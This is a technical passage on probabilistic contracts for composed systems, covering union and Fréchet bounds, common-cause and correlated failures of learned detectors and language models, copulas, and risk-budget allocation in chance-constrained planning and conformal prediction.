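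Both tests can fail to decide, in which case Li and colleagues propose bounds with more linear pieces, which are tighter but take longer to solve. On a system with 100 state variables, checking refinement with the simple bounds took about 20 milliseconds, a twentieth of the time the exact version took. With an under-approximation, $b=0$ does not mean that the statement is false, so each chance constraint and its negation need separate variables.

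### The aircraft power system

Their larger case is an aircraft's electrical network. Three generators, two of 100 kW and one of 85 kW, supply two groups of loads through switches, with batteries to cover shortfalls. The power demand of each load is a normal random variable. The contract assumes that the batteries start between 20% and 100% of full charge and that at least two generators work. Over a horizon of 20 steps, its guarantee includes the following:

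- At every step, each battery has at least 30% charge with probability 0.95.
- If a battery starts at 25% or less, there is a step among the next five at which it has at least 40% charge with probability 0.95.
- The controller disconnects any failed generator.

A high-level controller computes a new switching plan every 10 seconds by solving the optimisation, which has more than 400 variables. Solving took 0.05 seconds on average and 0.24 seconds at worst. A simpler low-level controller reacts every second and follows the plan only if it is safe.

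In the simulations, a 100 kW generator fails at second 34. The low-level controller immediately replaces it with the 85 kW generator, but the loads need more power than that, so the controller switches off the non-essential loads. At second 40, the new plan alternates the two remaining generators between the two groups, and all the loads have power again. At every step, each battery had at least 30% charge in more than 95% of the 500 simulated runs.

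This result supports the encoding more than the guarantee for a real aircraft, because the simulated loads follow the same distributions that the controller uses. It also concerns single steps, so the contract alone does not rule out a low battery at some point in every run.

### Linear systems and known distributions

The translation depends on strong assumptions about the system. Li and colleagues treat three kinds of system: linear systems with normally distributed noise, linear systems that switch at random between a finite number of modes, and systems without random motion but with normally distributed measurement errors. They present these as common in applications, and a learned vision system comes closest to the last. But a normal distribution around the true position describes small errors in position, not failures to detect a pedestrian at all.

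They also assume that the distributions are known. The framework cannot represent a confidence level, so an engineer who estimates a variance from test drives has to enter it as if it were exact. Li and colleagues point out that the random switching does not have to follow a normal distribution. This allows a wider range of models, but the probabilities must still be known.

They reduce computation with the linear approximation, and the solving times above show that this works for the systems they tried. The exact treatment of random switching may scale less well, since it needs a variable for every possible sequence of modes, and two modes over 20 steps give 1,048,576 sequences. Li and colleagues name accuracy and scalability as future work. Delahaye and Caillaud's algebra is much more general, but they concede that it has few direct applications and that computing its levels efficiently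 would require a narrower class of systems.

### Contracts for teams that learn

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) applies the algebra directly to learned components. A team's task is an automaton whose transitions are events, such as opening a gate. A contract covers a set of events and specifies a minimum success probability for each event, a time limit, and how the team chooses the next event.

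Two contracts can be composed if they share no events, and the composed contract is the union of their requirements. Modules that satisfy the two contracts also satisfy the composed one if their assignments of agents to events are compatible. This step does not multiply any probabilities, because each requirement concerns a single event.

The definitions restrict the dependence between agents but do not remove it. The team attempts only one event at a time, and agents that are not involved must be able to stay idle without interfering. The success probability of an event is the lowest over all situations in which the team might start it. Probabilities can therefore be multiplied along a sequence of events, because each one holds however the previous event ended. One agent can replace another if it meets the same requirements and fits the rest of the assignment. The paper leaves a refinement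 relation between contracts to future work.

In the main demonstration, a king, a knight and a rook move as in chess through a maze with gates, and 20% of their moves are replaced by random ones. The training algorithm assigns events to pieces, trains them, measures their success rates and reassigns the events on which they do badly. On one route, the king at first reached the throne with a probability of only 0.55, so the algorithm switched to another. Multiplying the six final estimates along the new route gives about 0.96. Only one successful run of the complete team is recorded.

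On three other tasks, each with five training runs, the teams succeeded in every final evaluation, and in small timing tests the competing methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. But the estimates for single events are not certified bounds. Each learned agent's estimate comes from 128 trials that start from sampled situations, whereas the contract concerns the worst starting situation. Even for sampled situations, 128 successes in 128 trials give a 95% lower confidence bound of only 0.977 on the success probability, and multiplying six such bounds gives about 0.87. The paper acknowledges the gap and says a certificate would need bounds that hold for every starting situation.

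## Combining the failure probabilities of several modules

Contract algebras that multiply success probabilities restrict the modules so that multiplying is correct. An integrator who cannot meet these restrictions can still combine failure probabilities of 0.005 for the detector, 0.002 for the planner and 0.001 for the brake controller, because the events' individual probabilities limit how often they can coincide. Let $F_i$ be the event that module $i$ breaks its contract during a crossing, and $p_i$ its probability. All the $p_i$ must refer to the same distribution of crossings, so no formula can combine the brake team's figure from dry summer roads with the detector team's figure from winter.

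### Bounds that hold for any dependence

In the vehicle, one broken contract is enough to lose the system guarantee. The probability that this happens satisfies

$$\max_i p_i \;\le\; P(F_1 \cup \dots \cup F_n) \;\le\; \min\Big(1, \sum_i p_i\Big).$$

The lower bound holds because the system fails whenever its least reliable module does. The upper bound, called the union bound, holds because every crossing in which the system fails contains at least one module failure. The share of crossings in which the system fails therefore cannot exceed the average number of module failures per crossing, which is the sum of the $p_i$.

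Redundant modules are different, because the system fails only if all of them fail together:

$$\max\Big(0, \sum_i p_i - (n-1)\Big) \;\le\; P(F_1 \cap \dots \cap F_n) \;\le\; \min_i p_i.$$

The modules cannot all fail together more often than the most reliable one fails, which gives the upper bound. The system survives if at least one module works, which has probability at most $\sum_i (1-p_i) = n - \sum_i p_i$ by the union bound. Subtracting this from 1 gives the lower bound. This bound is zero for reliable modules, but two detectors that each fail 60% of the time must fail together at least 20% of the time.

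These are the Fréchet bounds. George Boole knew the bounds for joint events in 1854, according to *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues, 2004). Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can tighten either pair without information about dependence, because some pattern of failures reaches each limit.

For the vehicle, suppose the three modules fail exactly as often as their contracts allow. The system's failure probability is then between 0.005 and 0.008. If the failures were independent, it would be $1 - 0.995 \times 0.998 \times 0.999 = 0.00798$. The union bound costs almost nothing compared with independence, because it errs only by counting crossings with two failures twice, and independent modules rarely fail in the same crossing. Failures that cluster, for instance on foggy evenings, could bring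 the true value down to 0.005. (Since the contract figures are upper limits, only the 0.008 is a guarantee. A detector that does better than its contract could bring the system below 0.005.)

The same sum applies to failures at successive time steps, where it grows much faster. The integrator can also start from a total allowed failure probability and divide it among the modules.

Confidence levels combine in the same way. If each of the three bounds comes from a test campaign with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is false is at most 15%, so the 0.008 bound has a confidence level of only 85%. To reach 95% for the system, each team can test at 98.3%. The detector team would then need 817 clean crossings instead of 598.

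### Two detectors and a shared cause

Suppose the integrator adds a second detector, so that the vehicle misses a person only if both detectors do. Each fails in one crossing out of 1,000. The possible results are much further apart than for the three modules in a chain:

| Dependence between failures | Three modules, any failure counts | Two detectors, both must fail |
|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 0.008 | 0 |
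| Independent | 0.00798 | 0.000001 |
| Failures coincide as far as possible | 0.005 | 0.001 |

The dependence changes the first result by a factor of 1.6. For the two detectors, the worst-case value is a thousand times the value under independence.

The worst case requires the detectors to fail on exactly the same crossings, but a weak link between them is enough to remove most of the benefit. Suppose that in one crossing out of 10,000, low sun blinds both cameras, and that the detectors otherwise fail independently. Each detector still fails with probability 0.001 in total, so its own failures outside the glare have a probability of about 0.0009. The probability of a joint failure is

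$$0.0001 + 0.9999 \times 0.0009^2 \approx 0.0001.$$

Sun glare causes only one in ten of each detector's failures but more than 99% of their joint failures. The probability that both fail is a hundred times the product of their individual failure probabilities, and improving either detector in ordinary conditions would hardly reduce it.

Engineers call such failures common-cause failures. Ferson and colleagues list vibration, humidity, contamination and a common manufacturing or repair history among the possible causes. They report that in engineering practice common causes can often dominate random hardware failures. Two learned detectors could also fail together because they were trained on the same images.

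Sometimes engineers know the direction of the dependence but not its strength. Weather and shared history, for example, usually make failures coincide more often than they would if they were independent. In that case, assuming independence gives a cautious upper bound on the failure probability of a system that fails if either of two modules does, but an optimistic lower bound for a system that fails only if both do.

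A second detector can also increase unnecessary stops, an effect the table leaves out. If either detector can stop the vehicle, a false alarm in either one causes an unnecessary stop, so the union bound applies to false alarms. If each detector raises a false alarm in 2% of crossings, the vehicle could stop unnecessarily in up to 4% of them.

### How often learned components fail together

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured this dependence for small image classifiers. They score each network 1 on an image it gets wrong and 0 otherwise, and take the correlation $\rho$ between the scores of two networks. If both have the failure probability $p$, then

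$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = p^2 + \rho\,p\,(1-p) \approx p^2 + \rho p.$$

For rare failures, the second term dominates unless $\rho$ is about as small as $p$. The correlation in the glare example is only 0.1.

On handwritten letters, the failures of two networks trained on the same images had a correlation of 0.71. Changing the architecture or the random starting weights barely affected the correlation, but training the networks on separate images reduced it to about 0.58. On small colour photographs, the correlation was about 0.74 with the same training images and 0.65 with separate ones. With a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each fail with probability 0.001 would fail together with probability 0.0006, so adding the second detector would prevent fewer than half of the failures.

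The networks were much less reliable than a vehicle's detector would have to be. They misread about 10% of the letters and misclassified about 30% of the photographs, and the correlation could be higher or lower at a failure rate of one in 1,000. Some of the letters were probably so ambiguous that any classifier would have had trouble with them.

Training networks to make different mistakes had limited success. Gottschalk and colleagues added a penalty for errors that two networks shared. A strong penalty brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left the correlation at about 0.5 and raised the combined system's accuracy from 93.5% by almost one percentage point.

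Giving the networks different inputs helped more. In another experiment, five networks each saw the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.24. All five were wrong on about 3% of the digits, whereas multiplying their separate error rates would have given 0.1%. The experiment was a simplified version of a vehicle with several sensors. The paper does not establish how errors would coincide between a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, which differ physically and not just in viewpoint.

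Language models show a similar pattern. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five of them on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between two models' correctness on the same problem. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models' errors coincide more often when the models share a developer or base architecture, and also when they are more accurate. If so, the two most accurate models chosen for a redundant system may tend to fail on the same inputs.

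In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), all 15 models tested were wrong on the same 1.6% of the questions. If the models had failed independently, each on half of the questions, they would all have been wrong on 0.003%. A majority vote of the 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models got a question wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer, so the vote often gave that answer too.

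### Testing the joint failure directly

The integrator can also run both detectors on the same crossings and count the joint failures. The formula for clean runs applies to the pair as it does to a single module. Showing with 95% confidence that the detectors fail together at most once in a million crossings takes about three million paired crossings without a joint failure. At 30 seconds each, that is almost three years of uninterrupted driving. Showing that each detector fails at most once in 1,000 crossings takes only about 3,000 clean crossings.

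This difference makes redundancy attractive to testers. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that at least 1.5 trillion labelled images would be needed to show directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver. With two independent systems, 52 million would be enough, since each would need to reach only the square root of the permitted failure probability. But if the two systems' failures had a correlation of 0.01, 37 billion would be needed.

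Testing for low correlation does not avoid the problem. With $N$ paired trials, the estimated correlation has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt N$. To use the product of the two failure probabilities, the integrator must show that the correlation is no larger than about $p$, which is 0.001 for the detectors, and this takes roughly $2.7/p^2$ trials, or 2.7 million. The formula is only approximate for rare yes-or-no events, but it agrees with the direct count. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving independence takes essentially as much data as testing the whole system.

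### Copulas

If joint failures are too rare to observe in tests, engineers can fit a model of dependence to more frequent events and extrapolate to the joint failures. Many such models use a copula, a function that describes how several quantities depend on each other, separately from each one's own distribution.

Take the position errors $X_1$ and $X_2$ of two detectors. Let $U_1$ be the rank of the first error among all the errors that detector makes, on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a value above 0.999 marks its worst crossings in 1,000. Define $U_2$ likewise. The copula $C(u_1, u_2)$ is the probability that $U_1 \le u_1$ and $U_2 \le u_2$. Sklar's theorem, as stated in *A Sklar-Type Decomposition for Positive Binary Distributions and a Gibbs Interpretation* (2026), covers any number of quantities. For any joint distribution function $F$ with separate distribution functions $F_1, \dots,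 F_n$, there is a copula such that

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = C\big(F_1(x_1), \dots, F_n(x_n)\big).$$

If the separate error distributions are continuous, only one copula combines them into the joint distribution. Engineers can then estimate each detector's error distribution from its own tests and the copula from paired tests. If each of two detectors fails when its error is among the worst fraction $p$ of its errors, the probability that both fail is $2p - 1 + C(1-p, 1-p)$.

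The Gaussian copula models dependence with correlated normal variables. The Student t copula also uses these variables but divides both by one shared random factor, which makes both errors extreme in some crossings. With a correlation of 0.5, both copulas give a probability of exactly one third that the two errors exceed their medians in the same crossing. But the probability that both errors are in their worst 0.1% is about 0.00005 under the Gaussian copula and 0.00026 under a t copula with four degrees of freedom, a setting that makes extreme values fairly common.

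The difference grows as failures become rarer. Tail dependence is the limit, as $p$ goes to zero, of the probability that a crossing is among the second detector's worst fraction $p$, given that it is among the first's. The Gaussian copula has zero tail dependence for any correlation below 1, so under that model sufficiently extreme errors are almost unrelated. This t copula has a tail dependence of about 0.25.

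Paired tests mostly contain ordinary errors, which give little information about the tail. In 3,000 paired crossings, the Gaussian copula predicts 0.16 joint failures on average and the t copula predicts 0.79, so under either model the most likely result is that the detectors never fail together. Engineers would therefore choose between the models largely on other grounds, such as whether they know of a condition that could degrade both detectors at once.

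The best-known case of a poor choice comes from finance. Before the crisis of 2007 and 2008, banks pooled mortgages and sold claims on the payments. The safest claims typically lost money only after about 20% of the pool had defaulted, so their value depended on how many borrowers would default together. *The Devil Is in the Tails* (Donnelly and Embrechts, 2010) argues that the Gaussian copula, which the industry adopted for its simplicity, was too simple for this purpose. The paper does not blame mathematics for the crisis, and points out that academics and practitioners had repeatedly exposed the model's flaws beforehand.

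The Gaussian copula can still be adequate for frequent errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) found that it reproduces the errors of real language models well. In the paper's introductory example, the language models are wrong between 19% and 28% of the time on average, so a good fit at such error rates does not show that the copula would also work for failures that happen once in 1,000 cases.

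If engineers record only whether each detector failed, the data determine the copula at just a few points. *Bernoulli amputation* (2024), which treats yes-or-no variables in a different application, shows that each coordinate of these points is 0, $1-p$ or 1. Many copulas agree at these points and differ elsewhere. Geenens (2019), in *An essay on copula modelling for discrete random vectors*, warns that this causes serious inconsistencies and proposes a different construction for discrete data. For two detectors, the only unknown is the probability that both fail, and a copula adds information only if the engineers also recorded something continuous, such as the position errors.

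The meaning of "correlation" also depends on the model. Ferson and colleagues consider two events with probabilities 0.29 and 0.22 and set the correlation to 0.2. If this is the correlation between the events' yes-or-no scores, both events occur together with probability 0.101. If it is the parameter of a Frank copula, the probability is 0.0695. An integrator who receives a correlation from a supplier therefore has to ask how the supplier defined it.

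### Conditional failure probabilities

A middle course is to estimate only the part of the dependence that the calculation needs. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(F_1 \cap F_2) = P(F_1)\,P(F_2 \mid F_1).$$

The integrator needs to know how often the second detector fails in crossings where the first has failed. If the failures were independent, this rate would be 0.001, the same as in any other crossing. In the glare example it is about 0.1, because sun glare causes one in ten of the first detector's failures.

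Estimating this conditional probability from ordinary driving takes about as many crossings as testing the pair directly. Showing that it is at most 0.1 requires the second detector to be right in 29 crossings where the first failed, and collecting that many failures takes about 29,000 crossings. Testing the pair directly for a joint probability of 0.0001 takes about 30,000. Engineers need fewer crossings if they can produce failures of the first detector on purpose, for example in a simulator, and test the second on them. The estimate is sound only if the produced failures resemble the natural ones, and a simulator without low sun would make it far too low.

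For modules in a chain, the rule gives the probability that all three guarantees hold:

$$P(G_1)\,P(G_2 \mid G_1)\,P(G_3 \mid G_1 \cap G_2) = 0.995 \times 0.998 \times 0.999.$$

This is the same product that independence would give, but it doesn't assume independence. It requires the planner's 0.002 to be its failure probability in crossings where the detector was right, and the brake controller's 0.001 to be its failure probability in crossings where both the detector and the planner were right.

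It also determines whether the planner's figure must include crossings in which the detector has failed. Under the conditional reading, the planner breaks its contract in $0.995 \times 0.002 = 0.00199$ of all crossings. Under the implication reading, a crossing in which the detector fails counts as a pass for the planner, and the planner breaks its contract in at most 0.002 of all crossings. The planner adds at most 0.002 to the sum under both readings, so the 0.008 holds for either one.

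### A program logic that adds failure probabilities

Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2016), in *A program logic for union bounds*, turned the union bound into proof rules for programs that make random choices. They extend the conditions that Floyd and Hoare attached to the beginning and end of a program with a number $\beta$. The statement

$$\vdash_\beta c : \Phi \Rightarrow \Psi$$

means that if the program $c$ starts in any state satisfying $\Phi$, it ends in a state satisfying $\Psi$ except with probability at most $\beta$. The conditions describe single states and do not mention probabilities, which simplifies the proofs.

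When one command follows another, the failure probabilities add:

$$\frac{\vdash_{\beta_1} c_1 : \Phi \Rightarrow \Theta \qquad \vdash_{\beta_2} c_2 : \Theta \Rightarrow \Psi}{\vdash_{\beta_1+\beta_2} c_1; c_2 : \Phi \Rightarrow \Psi}$$

A loop that runs at most $k$ times, with failure probability at most $\beta$ each time, has a total failure probability of at most $k\beta$. If both branches of an "if" command have failure probability at most $\beta$, so does the whole command, because only one branch runs. Two conditions proved for the same program can be joined with "and" by adding their failure probabilities. Barthe and colleagues prove that every statement derived with these rules is true. They also show how to translate such proofs into ordinary program logic by adding a variable that tracks the total failure probability.

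One of their examples is a program that picks the best option from a list using private data. To protect the people in the data, it adds random noise to each option's score. With $m$ options and privacy setting $\varepsilon$, the noise on one score stays within $\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\log\frac{m}{\beta}$ except with probability $\beta/m$. The failure probabilities for the $m$ scores add up to $\beta$, so all the noise stays within this margin except with probability at most $\beta$. When it does, the chosen option's score before noise is at most two margins below the best one.

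The union bound does not require a much wider margin in this program, because widening the margin slightly makes each step's failure probability much smaller. With $\beta = 0.05$, going from 10 options to 1,000 less than doubles the margin. But permitting a larger position error does not reduce the probability that a detector misses a person altogether.

Another example is a series of questions, each of which may depend on the earlier answers. Adding the bounds for the steps is still valid because each bound holds from every state that satisfies its step's starting condition. The rule for successive commands requires the same kind of bound for a detector that controls, through the planner, what it sees next. The detector's 0.005 is only an average over crossings, so that rule does not apply. The "and" rule applies if the whole crossing is treated as one program with three conditions, and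 it gives 0.008.

The logic does not support reasoning about independence. For two redundant detectors, it can prove that the probability of both being wrong is at most 0.001, since this follows from the first detector alone, but it cannot derive the 0.000001 that would follow from independence. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) later introduced an automated method, and *Higher-order probabilistic adversarial computations* (2021) extended the logic to programs that take other programs as inputs.

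### Whether to model the dependence

The main argument for bounds without assumptions is that nobody has to defend a claim about how the modules' failures depend on each other. Such a claim would be hard to defend because the modules usually come from separate teams that haven't seen each other's failures, and because it would concern rare events that tests seldom reach. For modules in a chain, the bound is also only slightly looser than the one obtained by assuming independence. If the modules' failure probabilities sum to $s$, assuming independence lowers the bound by at most $s^2/2$, which is 0.00003 for the vehicle.

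The bound that assumes nothing about dependence between failures is the same for two redundant detectors with failure probability 0.001 each as for one of them alone, even if one uses a camera and the other a radar. An integrator who relied only on this bound would have no reason to install the second detector, though it might prevent most of the accidents. The bound can also become too loose for a long chain of modules. With 100 modules at 0.01 each, the sum is 1, which is uninformative, while the true failure probability could be as low as 0.01 if the failures always coincided.

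A model of shared causes accounts for the benefit of redundancy, but it relies on a complete list of causes. If mud also blinds both cameras in one crossing out of 10,000, the joint failure probability is 0.0002 instead of the calculated 0.0001, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the error. A copula that fits the ordinary errors well but has the wrong tail can also give a wrong joint failure probability without any sign of the problem.

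For the vehicle, it seems best to add the failure probabilities along the chain and, for the redundant detectors, to claim only the joint failure probability that paired tests can support. If a pair completes 30,000 crossings without a joint failure, the tests support an upper bound of 0.0001 at 95% confidence, ten times lower than for a single detector. Any claim between that and one in a million would depend on a model of how the detectors' failures are related, and the integrator should state that model as an assumption in the system's contract.

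## Dividing a system risk budget among modules and time steps

The integrator can also work in the opposite direction. Suppose a regulator allows the whole vehicle a failure probability of 0.008 per crossing. This is its risk budget $\Delta$, and the integrator has to decide how much of it each module may use. By the union bound, any allowances $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_n$ that add up to at most $\Delta$ are sound, however the modules' failures depend on each other. Some divisions are much cheaper to meet than others, so the integrator faces an optimisation problem:

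$$\text{minimise } \sum_i C_i(\varepsilon_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i \varepsilon_i \le \Delta, \quad \varepsilon_i \ge 0,$$

where $C_i(\varepsilon_i)$ is the cost of showing that module $i$ fails with probability at most $\varepsilon_i$.

### The cheapest split for the delivery vehicle

Suppose one test crossing costs 25 units for the detector, 4 for the planner and 1 for the brake controller. The detector costs the most because people have to label its images. At 95% confidence, each team needs about $3/\varepsilon_i$ clean crossings, so its campaign costs about $3c_i/\varepsilon_i$, where $c_i$ is its cost per crossing. The factor of 3 is the same for every team, so it does not affect the best split.

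An equal split gives each module 0.00267 and has a relative cost of $30/0.00267 = 11{,}250$. It is sound but wasteful. Raising a module's allowance slightly lowers the relative cost by $c_i/\varepsilon_i^2$ per unit of failure probability, and at the equal split this saving is 25 times larger for the detector than for the brake controller. Moving allowance from the brakes to the detector therefore lowers the total cost until the savings are equal. At that point $c_i/\varepsilon_i^2$ is the same for every module, which means that the allowances are proportional to the square roots of the costs:

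$$\varepsilon_i = \Delta\,\frac{\sqrt{c_i}}{\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}}, \qquad \text{relative cost} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \sqrt{c_j}\big)^2}{\Delta}.$$

The square roots are 5, 2 and 1, so the allowances are 0.005, 0.002 and 0.001, and the relative cost is $64/0.008 = 8{,}000$. In actual test crossings, the two splits compare as follows:

| Module | Equal split: clean crossings | Equal split: cost | Cheapest split: clean crossings | Cheapest split: cost |
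|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 1,122 | 28,050 | 598 | 14,950 |
| Planner | 1,122 | 4,488 | 1,497 | 5,988 |
| Brake controller | 1,122 | 1,122 | 2,995 | 2,995 |
| Total | 3,366 | 33,660 | 5,090 | 23,933 |

The cheapest split needs more crossings than an equal split but costs 29% less. The saving depends on how much the modules' costs differ. If the costs were equal, the best allowances would be equal too. With three modules, the saving cannot exceed two thirds.

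To reach 95% confidence for the whole vehicle, the integrator must also divide the permitted 5% chance of a false bound among the three campaigns. This division matters less because the number of crossings each campaign needs varies only with the logarithm of its share. With the allowances above, dividing the 5% in the ratio 5:2:1 instead of equally lowers the cost by about 5%.

### Allocation over the steps of a plan

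A similar problem arises when a controller plans several time steps ahead. *Iterative Risk Allocation* (Ono and Williams, 2008) limits the probability that a plan violates any constraint at any step, such as the probability that a racing car hits a wall between start and finish. This joint chance constraint is hard to compute with because it involves the probability of many related events at once.

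The union bound lets the planner replace the joint constraint with separate ones. If the car may violate constraint $i$ at step $k$ with probability at most $\delta_{k,i}$, and these allowances add up to at most $\Delta$, the whole plan respects the budget. According to *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014), Prékopa first presented this reformulation in 1999. For a linear system with normally distributed disturbances, each separate constraint becomes a safety margin. The planned position must stay away from the limit by at least

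$$m(\delta) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the position error in the direction of the limit and $\Phi^{-1}$ gives the percentiles of the standard normal distribution. A larger allowance permits a smaller margin.

Blackmore, Li and Williams had earlier given every constraint the same share of the risk budget. With ten steps, two limits per step and a budget of 0.05, each of the 20 constraints gets 0.0025 and needs a margin of $2.81\sigma$. But a car usually comes close to a wall at only a few steps, and the shares for the other steps go unused. If only two constraints matter, each could have almost 0.025, and the margin would fall to $1.96\sigma$.

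The planner does not know beforehand which constraints will matter, because that depends on the path, and the path depends on the margins. Ono and Williams therefore alternate between the two:

1. Give every constraint the same allowance.
2. Compute the cheapest plan with the resulting margins.
3. Find the active constraints, those at which the plan runs exactly along its margin. If all constraints are active, or none are, stop.
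4. For each inactive constraint, calculate the actual probability $p$ of violating it under this plan, and lower its allowance from $\delta$ to $\alpha\delta + (1-\alpha)p$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1.
5. Divide the freed allowance equally among the active constraints.
6. Return to step 2, and stop when the cost no longer changes noticeably.

(The stopping rule in the printed algorithm has its inequality reversed. *Stochastic Data-Driven Predictive Control with Equivalence to Stochastic MPC* (2023) restates the procedure with the rule in step 6.)

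In the example with two active constraints, if the plan violates each of the other 18 with probability 0.0001, then $\alpha = 0.7$ lowers their allowances from 0.0025 to 0.00178 each and frees 0.013 in total. Dividing this equally between the two active constraints raises each one's allowance to 0.009 and shrinks its margin from $2.81\sigma$ to $2.37\sigma$ in one round.

The cost never rises from one round to the next, because the old plan still satisfies the tightened inactive constraints and loosening the active ones only adds possible plans. Ono and Williams also prove that choosing the allowances is a convex problem if the cost is convex and the budget is at most 0.5, so every local optimum is a global one. Their procedure can still stop too early, because all constraints may be active before the allocation is optimal.

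They compared it with other methods on 237 randomly generated problems with a budget of 0.05. The cost is the total control effort:

| Method | Cost | Computing time | Probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative risk allocation | 0.0906 | 0.33 s | 0.0378 |
| Subgradient method, 300 rounds | 0.0978 | 26.4 s | 0.0183 |
| Ellipsoidal relaxation | 0.3502 | 0.05 s | below 0.00001 |
| Particle control | 0.0959 | 212.2 s | 0.0281 |

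The subgradient method optimises the same allowances with a general-purpose technique. Ellipsoidal relaxation replaces the joint constraint with a far stricter one, and its plans use almost four times as much control effort. Particle control plans against a sample of random disturbances and is guaranteed to meet the budget only as the sample size goes to infinity. The table omits the equal split, so it doesn't show how much reallocation alone saves.

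*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (2020) compares an equal split of a 0.03 risk budget with iterative allocation. The true failure probability of the plans was far below the budget under the equal split and very close to it under iterative allocation. *Iterative Decomposition of Joint Chance Constraints in OPF* (2020), which studies power grid operation, combines risk allocation with another iterative method and attributes most of the reduction in conservatism to the allocation.

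How the risk budget is divided matters more when less is known about the errors. *Stochastic model predictive control with joint chance constraints* uses the Cantelli–Chebyshev inequality to handle disturbances for which only the mean and variance are known. For a single limit with risk allowance $\delta$, the inequality gives a margin of $\sigma\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$, which is $20\sigma$ for an allowance of 0.0025 and $6.2\sigma$ for 0.025. Moving the allowance to where the plan needs it cuts the margin by 69%, compared with 30% for normally distributed errors.

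### Allocation with learned predictors

The errors of a neural network that predicts where pedestrians will walk have no known distribution. Engineers can set error margins with conformal prediction, which doesn't need one, but a small risk allowance requires a lot of data. Dividing a risk budget of 0.05 equally over 20 prediction steps leaves 0.0025 per step, and the margin is infinite with fewer than 399 calibration trajectories.

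Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming*, avoid dividing the risk budget among time steps. They multiply the error at each step by a weight, take the largest result as the score of the whole trajectory, and calibrate that score at 0.05, for which 19 trajectories are enough. The weights replace the per-step risk allowances, since a step with a small weight gets a wide margin. On simulated pedestrians with a 95% target, an equal split of the budget covered the complete path in 99.45% of cases, while the weighted score covered it in 95.58% with much smaller regions. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) also uses a threshold on the trajectory's error to tighten the planner's constraints.

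Separate allowances give the engineer more control, as Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, shows with a four-step predictor. He calibrates each step on the same 120 trajectories and adds up both the risks and the chances that a calibration misleads. A controller then picks the largest constant input that keeps the predicted output, plus its margin, below a limit. All three splits in the table have the same total budget of 0.22:

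| Allowances for steps 1 to 4 | Confidence | Average input | Average probability of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.07 | 92.6% | 0.349 | 0.0174 |
| 0.055 at every step | 91.0% | 0.333 | 0.0123 |
| 0.07, 0.06, 0.05, 0.04 | 92.6% | 0.237 | 0.0025 |

The later steps limit the input in this problem, so giving them less risk makes the controller about a third less effective. The last row is also the safest, and an engineer might reasonably prefer it, but it is more cautious than the budget requires.

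In all three cases the predictor's true risk of leaving its margins at some step averaged about 0.06, far below 0.22. Most of this difference comes from requiring a confidence level above 90% with only 120 trajectories. The average risks of the four steps add up to 0.083, and the combined risk is lower than this sum because failures at different steps overlap. Calafiore also calibrated the largest error over the four steps as a single score, which gave slightly narrower margins but the same margin at every step.

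Calibrating a chain of learned modules together can be less conservative than giving each module its own allowance, because this accounts for how their errors coincide. *ConRAD* (Horchidan, Zeiher and colleagues, 2026) studies database queries in which neural networks fill in missing facts over several stages, and a budget limits the share of correct answers a query may lose. When each stage of a three-stage query had a separate allowance, the system found more of the correct answers than required, but over 60% of what it returned was wrong. Adjusting all the stages through one shared parameter reduced these errors. The guarantee holds on average over queries, and the measured share of correct answers found still fell up to 0.046 below the target.

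*PASC* (Kotte, 2026) gives more mixed evidence. It calibrates the largest error score across three language-processing stages. At a 90% target, all three stages were right in 96.4% of cases with this joint method, compared with 93.4% for the equal split, and the prediction sets were the same size. But at an 80% target, the joint method reached only 76.6%, below its guarantee, while the equal split reached 88.7%.

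Joint calibration is poorly suited to modules from different suppliers because it needs data from the finished system and gives no supplier a risk limit to meet. Separate limits can go into contracts before anyone has built the modules. *Heterogeneous Predictor-based Risk-Aware Planning with Conformal Prediction in Dense, Uncertain Environments* (2025) divides a budget of prediction effort instead of probability, using an accurate predictor where it most improves safety and a lightweight one elsewhere.

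### Choosing the shares after seeing the data

The integrator may revise the modules' allowances after the tests. Suppose each team fixes its number of crossings and its confidence level in advance, and the Clopper-Pearson bounds are 0.0048 for the detector, 0.0026 for the planner and 0.0005 for the brakes. The planner's bound exceeds its allowance of 0.002, but the three bounds sum to 0.0079, which is within the vehicle's budget. This conclusion is sound because all three bounds hold simultaneously with the combined confidence, whatever the allowances were. Changing the confidence levels or the number of crossings in response to the results would be unsound.

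In conformal prediction, the permitted miss rate has to be fixed before looking at the calibration data, because it determines which calibration error becomes the margin. In *Aggregating Conformal Prediction Sets via α-Allocation*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) examine what happens when the data influence this choice. They calculate several prediction sets for the same quantity, divide the permitted miss rate among them, and keep only the values that all the sets contain. Choosing the shares that make this overlap smallest on the calibration data removes the exact guarantee. In two of their three main experiments, coverage fell slightly below the 90% target, and the shortfall shrank as the data grew from 100 to 600 examples.

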